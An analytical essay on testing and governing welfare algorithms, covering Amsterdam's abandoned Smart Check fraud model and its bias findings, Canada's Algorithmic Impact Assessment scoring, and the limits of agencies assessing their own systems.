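Amsterdam carried out more of this procedure than most public bodies do. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model to flag for investigators any welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Caseworkers had been doing this screening. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, even though investigators could demand bank records and visit people's homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

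It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
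| Flagged applicants who did not merit investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treats Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the others. The measures conflict because past investigations had labelled a larger share of non-Dutch applications as worth investigating (the figures imply 60 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applications). When groups differ in this way, no adjustment to an imperfect model can equalise all the measures. The labels may also reflect old prejudices. The city chose the third measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of pointless investigations.

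The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its own caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

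To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much weight it gave to different past cases. The gap between Western and non-Western nationals nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports' analysis found that the correction widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

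In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It probably flagged more people because its threshold was too low. Over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. It is harder to explain why the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

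Some of the gap may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, it would take about 300 wrong flags to distinguish a 22 per cent gap from random variation. Even if the model had flagged twice as many people as caseworkers usually did, it would have produced only 224 flags, including correct ones. The city may therefore have been unable to tell whether its model was biased, and that uncertainty would still be a poor basis for using it on everyone.

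### What Amsterdam's staff did, and what people concluded

During the pilot, one enforcement officer checked whether an application flagged by the model deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee in another department made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public record of the tool in the Algorithm Register. Income support staff handled the unflagged applications and could refer them for investigation. The city also wrote instructions and trained employees to counter automation bias. None of these steps measures how often staff accepted a wrong flag, which the city could have measured by deliberately inserting wrong flags.

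Accounts differ on whether the pilot included a proper comparison between the model and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city stopped making the comparison just when the results began to affect real people.

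Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination but wanted about 12 more months of testing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on the model, later said the city had no appetite for using AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

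Critics objected to the experiment itself. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, agreed that it had used every recommended tool, including a bias test and a human rights assessment, but he considered it wrong to judge people by predictions drawn from past data. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the experiment in March 2022, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

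Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made the fair criticism that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. An assessment that measures the existing process also creates a duty to fix it, but Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. For that money, it learned from 1,600 applications, rather than from years of use, that the model did not work. But benefit recipients had questioned whether using the model was justified at all, and the city could have answered that before paying for one.

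### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government requires both an assessment and, for systems with a high impact, human involvement. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only assist the official who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer. The directive applies even if the system only summarizes a client's file, provided an officer uses the summary to determine eligibility. It also applies to pilots that affect real clients, as Amsterdam's did.

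The directive also covers rules-based software, but not programs that merely do calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. It excludes national security systems and some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

Before launching a system, a Canadian federal department must complete and publish a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score.

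That deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which is level III. With 62 points for risk reduction, its score falls to 45 per cent, which is level II. With 61 points, it stays on level III.

The level determines how much human involvement the system needs. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its current guidance still ties the extent of human involvement to the level. Departments themselves answer the questions that produce the score and so determine the level.

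The score is less reliable because departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, a department that never investigated a problem can therefore get a lower risk score than one that investigated and found it.

Outside experts are supposed to catch such gaps. At least one must review a system at level II or III, and at least two at level IV. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers check the answers and the supporting documents but don't necessarily repeat the department's tests. The department chooses the reviewers but must deal with conflicts of interest. It publishes the review or a summary before launch, and can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason.

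There is little evidence about the quality of these assessments. When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on an earlier revision of the directive, participants asked for published assessments to be better and easier to find, and for a review of whether the existing requirements worked. For the latest revision, the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official sign a summary of compliance before each launch. The stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that it had been patchy or unknown. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and made the questions more detailed. These sources do not show whether departments that complete the questionnaire make fewer wrong decisions.

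### When the owner writes the assessment

One objection is that risk assessments are often just paperwork. The body that wants the system usually writes the assessment, and it has a strong incentive to reach a convenient answer. Yorke notes that under the EU's AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. American federal agencies can use a reviewer from their own staff. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required under earlier federal AI rules.

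Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check still claims that the model assesses applications better than staff and reduces unnecessary investigations, although the pilot found neither. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot, and correctly lists Smart Check as out of use.

Outside assessors help most when they can choose their own questions. Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved Smart Check, but journalists found the disparity for parents. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains how the journalists did this without seeing anyone's private data. They sent their tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real records and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, a regulator or university could use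 the same method for other systems.

Such work is possible only if the agency publishes figures that someone can check. Yorke proposes a short record of the version tested, the cases excluded, the results, the rule for sending outputs to a reviewer, and anything the agency did not test. She hasn't tried it out. I think the list of what was not tested would be the most useful part, because an agency that had to write "we have not measured how many errors our reviewers correct" would find it harder to present the reviewers as a safeguard.

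As Robodebt showed, an assessment also needs someone willing to act on bad news. In Canada, the expert's report goes to the senior official responsible for the programme, who may be keen to launch it. The assessment would be harder to ignore if the system couldn't start until a different official confirmed that it had met the limits. Groot Wassink had that kind of power in Amsterdam. He also expected political criticism if he went ahead with a biased model, which may have mattered as much as any procedure.

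### Small tools and small agencies

For a tool that suggests which office should answer a letter, the full procedure would be a greater burden than the mistakes it prevents. A one-page description of what could go wrong and a monthly check of some letters would be enough, unless a misdirected letter could make someone miss a deadline. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses, and Canada's 2023 text required no peer review at level I.

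The test itself need not be very expensive. Caseworkers could review 300 test files for $1,000, at the $40 an hour and five minutes a file that Chohlas-Wood assumed for food benefits. Establishing the right answers would add $6,000, at half an hour a file.

A small agency's decisions can still have high stakes, since losing rent money is as bad for an applicant in a small town as in a large city. But if a town refuses 200 claims a year and 5 per cent of those refusals are wrong, there are only ten errors a year, too few to measure how often the software fails for any particular group. Towns that use the same software could pool their cases to measure its error rate. Each would still have to test its own caseworkers, because reviewers differ so much between offices.

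A town that can't afford even this can spend less by letting its caseworkers decide on refusals without seeing the software's recommendation. They will make mistakes, but none from following a wrong recommendation.
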